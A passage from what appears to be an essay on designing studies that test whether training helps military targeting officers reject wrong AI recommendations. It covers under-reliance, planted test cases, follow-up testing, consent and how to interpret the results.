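An officer who rejected every recommendation would never approve a wrong target, but would be useless and, in air defence, might get people killed. The study therefore also has to count refusals of correct recommendations, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls under-reliance.

People could easily reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Changing the display made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was right. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

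A course could instead make its graduates more reluctant to approve anything. That would be the main effect if their rejection rate rose by 14 points for both wrong and correct recommendations. Researchers should calculate P separately for wrongful attacks and wrongful refusals, because a combined score would require deciding how many missed targets are as bad as one bombed clinic, which is not a statistical question.

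### Testing people again

Tests on the last day of a course measure what people have just heard, so researchers should test operators again after six and twelve months, with new targets and new machine errors. Studies of firearms training often lack a follow-up test. *When failure is not an option*, which tested a course on when to shoot, could not include one. *A novel integrated training program for police pistol use* leaves long-term retention and transfer to real police work for later research.

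Each test also gives operators practice for the next, as the first missed alarm did in the spacecraft simulation, so some operators should skip the first test and take only a later one. Some people will also leave or change jobs. If a fifth do so within six months, each group needs to start with about 690 people to keep 552.

### Planted test cases in live work

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted cases during ordinary work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners tend to miss them and get almost no feedback. With the added images, screeners see threats more often and learn how well they are doing. Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the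 added images. At many airports, European rules require screeners who find too few to take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

The method depends on screeners being unable to tell a planted image from a real one. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Most of these images showed threats placed among loose items in a tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, but a screener who learns to spot bad editing will score well without getting better at finding bombs. A targeting officer could similarly learn to recognize test files by their unusually neat photographs.

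A military version could add a clinic mislabelled as a barracks to an officer's target list. Hunter and colleagues suggest a rate of one planted case per thousand for doctors' emails. At that rate, an officer handling 50 targets an hour would see a planted case about every 20 hours, which would be enough to monitor a large unit but not to judge one person quickly.

The danger is much greater than at an airport, where a false alarm usually leads only to a bag search. A planted target mistaken for a real one could lead to a strike. Officers might also dismiss a genuine warning as another test. Hunter and colleagues conclude that military drills must stay in a dedicated training environment, and they are right about anything connected to a weapon.

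A safer compromise would be to have officers spend part of a normal shift working through a copy of an old target list on computers not connected to the strike system. They would still have the fatigue, interruptions and colleagues of real work. Researchers could randomly assign cases to busy and quiet hours and compare the errors of officers who had taken different courses. Because the researchers would not control the pressure, a difference in errors between busy and quiet hours could have other causes, such as who was on duty.

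### From the simulator to real operations

Simulators would make the main study safe and repeatable, but a high P in a simulator may not carry over to real work. Thompson and colleagues are developing an immersive system that presents soldiers with moral problems and records their decisions, behaviour and physical stress. They describe early evidence that immersive training may improve moral awareness and help people regulate stress. But they say it is uncertain whether the training has a protective effect, how long its effects last, whether it could cause harm, and whether its effects carry over to operations.

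The work of weapons operators is easier to simulate than that of infantry because much of it already takes place on a screen. A study of officers who approve targets would need a faithful copy of their usual workstation rather than a virtual-reality headset. The simulation should include dull stretches as well as emergencies. Like other simulations, it would test perception better than willingness.

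Researchers can test transfer in steps. They could train operators and measure P in one simulator, then measure it again in a simulator with a different display, and later in a large field exercise with real commanders. If P fell from 0.5 in the first simulator to 0.1 in the exercise, most of the protection would have failed to transfer even to an exercise. A P that stayed near 0.5 would be encouraging but would not prove that the protection survives combat.

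### Ethical and practical obstacles

People behave differently if they know which recommendation is a trap, so the study requires some deception. In the Canadian field experiments that Thompson and colleagues describe, volunteers agreed at the start of the day to take part in research on operational decisions and to be filmed. The researchers did not tell them which event mattered or that moral choices were the subject, and they kept cameras and questionnaires out of sight until the event was over. Weapons operators could consent in the same way to unannounced tests over several months.

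Free consent is harder to get in a hierarchy, because a commander's request can sound like an order. Outside researchers should recruit the volunteers, and commanders should not learn who declined. Afterwards, researchers should explain the study to all participants, including what the machine does well, so that they do not start rejecting its good advice. Hunter and colleagues add that constant testing can make staff anxious and that investigators should monitor morale.

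Caspar and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically use force or threats to make someone act against their will. The study can include an impatient senior officer but not a real threat of punishment for refusing to fire, so it would provide little evidence about the effects of the most coercive orders. Reviews in the accountability groups could still have mild consequences, such as repeating part of the course.

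The researchers could use invented targets and a fictional country, and keep the weapon's real weaknesses out of the published results. Because secrecy makes it easy for a force to publish only good news, they should register the main outcome, the sample size and the date of each test with an independent body before the study starts. Some details can remain private, as they did when *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025) registered the first trial with AI-trained physicians. The force should also agree in advance to publish the four error rates whatever they are.

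Real errors are too rare to replace planted ones. If one approval in 1,000 were wrong and a course halved that rate, detecting the improvement would take about 47,000 approvals per group, and estimating P would take far more. Someone would also have to establish the truth about every target. Real incidents are still useful for choosing which errors to plant.

The last obstacle is that no responsible force puts untrained operators in charge of weapons. The physician trials also lacked an untrained group, since every participant had AI training. Researchers can solve this by testing trainees before they qualify. Half could take the judgment course first, and the other half the technical course. Researchers would test everyone between the two courses, after the same short introduction to the screen. All trainees would complete both courses before handling a real weapon.

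If the operators are already qualified, the researchers could offer a new course to randomly chosen units first and to the rest a few months later. "Untrained" would then mean "without this course", and P would measure only the protection the course adds to what the operators already know, so a low P would not show that their earlier training was useless.

### Results that would favour each side

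The two sides should agree beforehand on the smallest P that would matter, perhaps 0.2. The situationists would then need a confidence interval entirely below that value, because a result that is not statistically significant does not show that P is zero.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| P is well above 0.2 after a year, even for new machine errors, and wrongful refusals do not rise | The claim that training protects judgment |
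| Trained operators make fewer errors in both conditions, but P is clearly below 0.2 | The situationists, though the course would still be worth giving |
| P is high for machine errors in the course and near zero for new ones | The situationists on general protection, and the training side on rehearsing known faults |
| P is high in the simulator and near zero in a field exercise | The situationists, because the protection did not transfer |
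| Expecting a review reduces the harm from pressure, but the course does not | Conduct standards over instruction |
| Wrongful attacks fall, but wrongful refusals rise by as much | Neither side, since operators may only have become more cautious |

Training may not be the best remedy even if P is high. In the invented example, training cut the error rate under the deadline from 40% to 26%, but giving untrained operators enough time would have cut it to 10%. A force that can slow the work down should compare the drawbacks of doing so with the cost of the course before it relies on the course alone.
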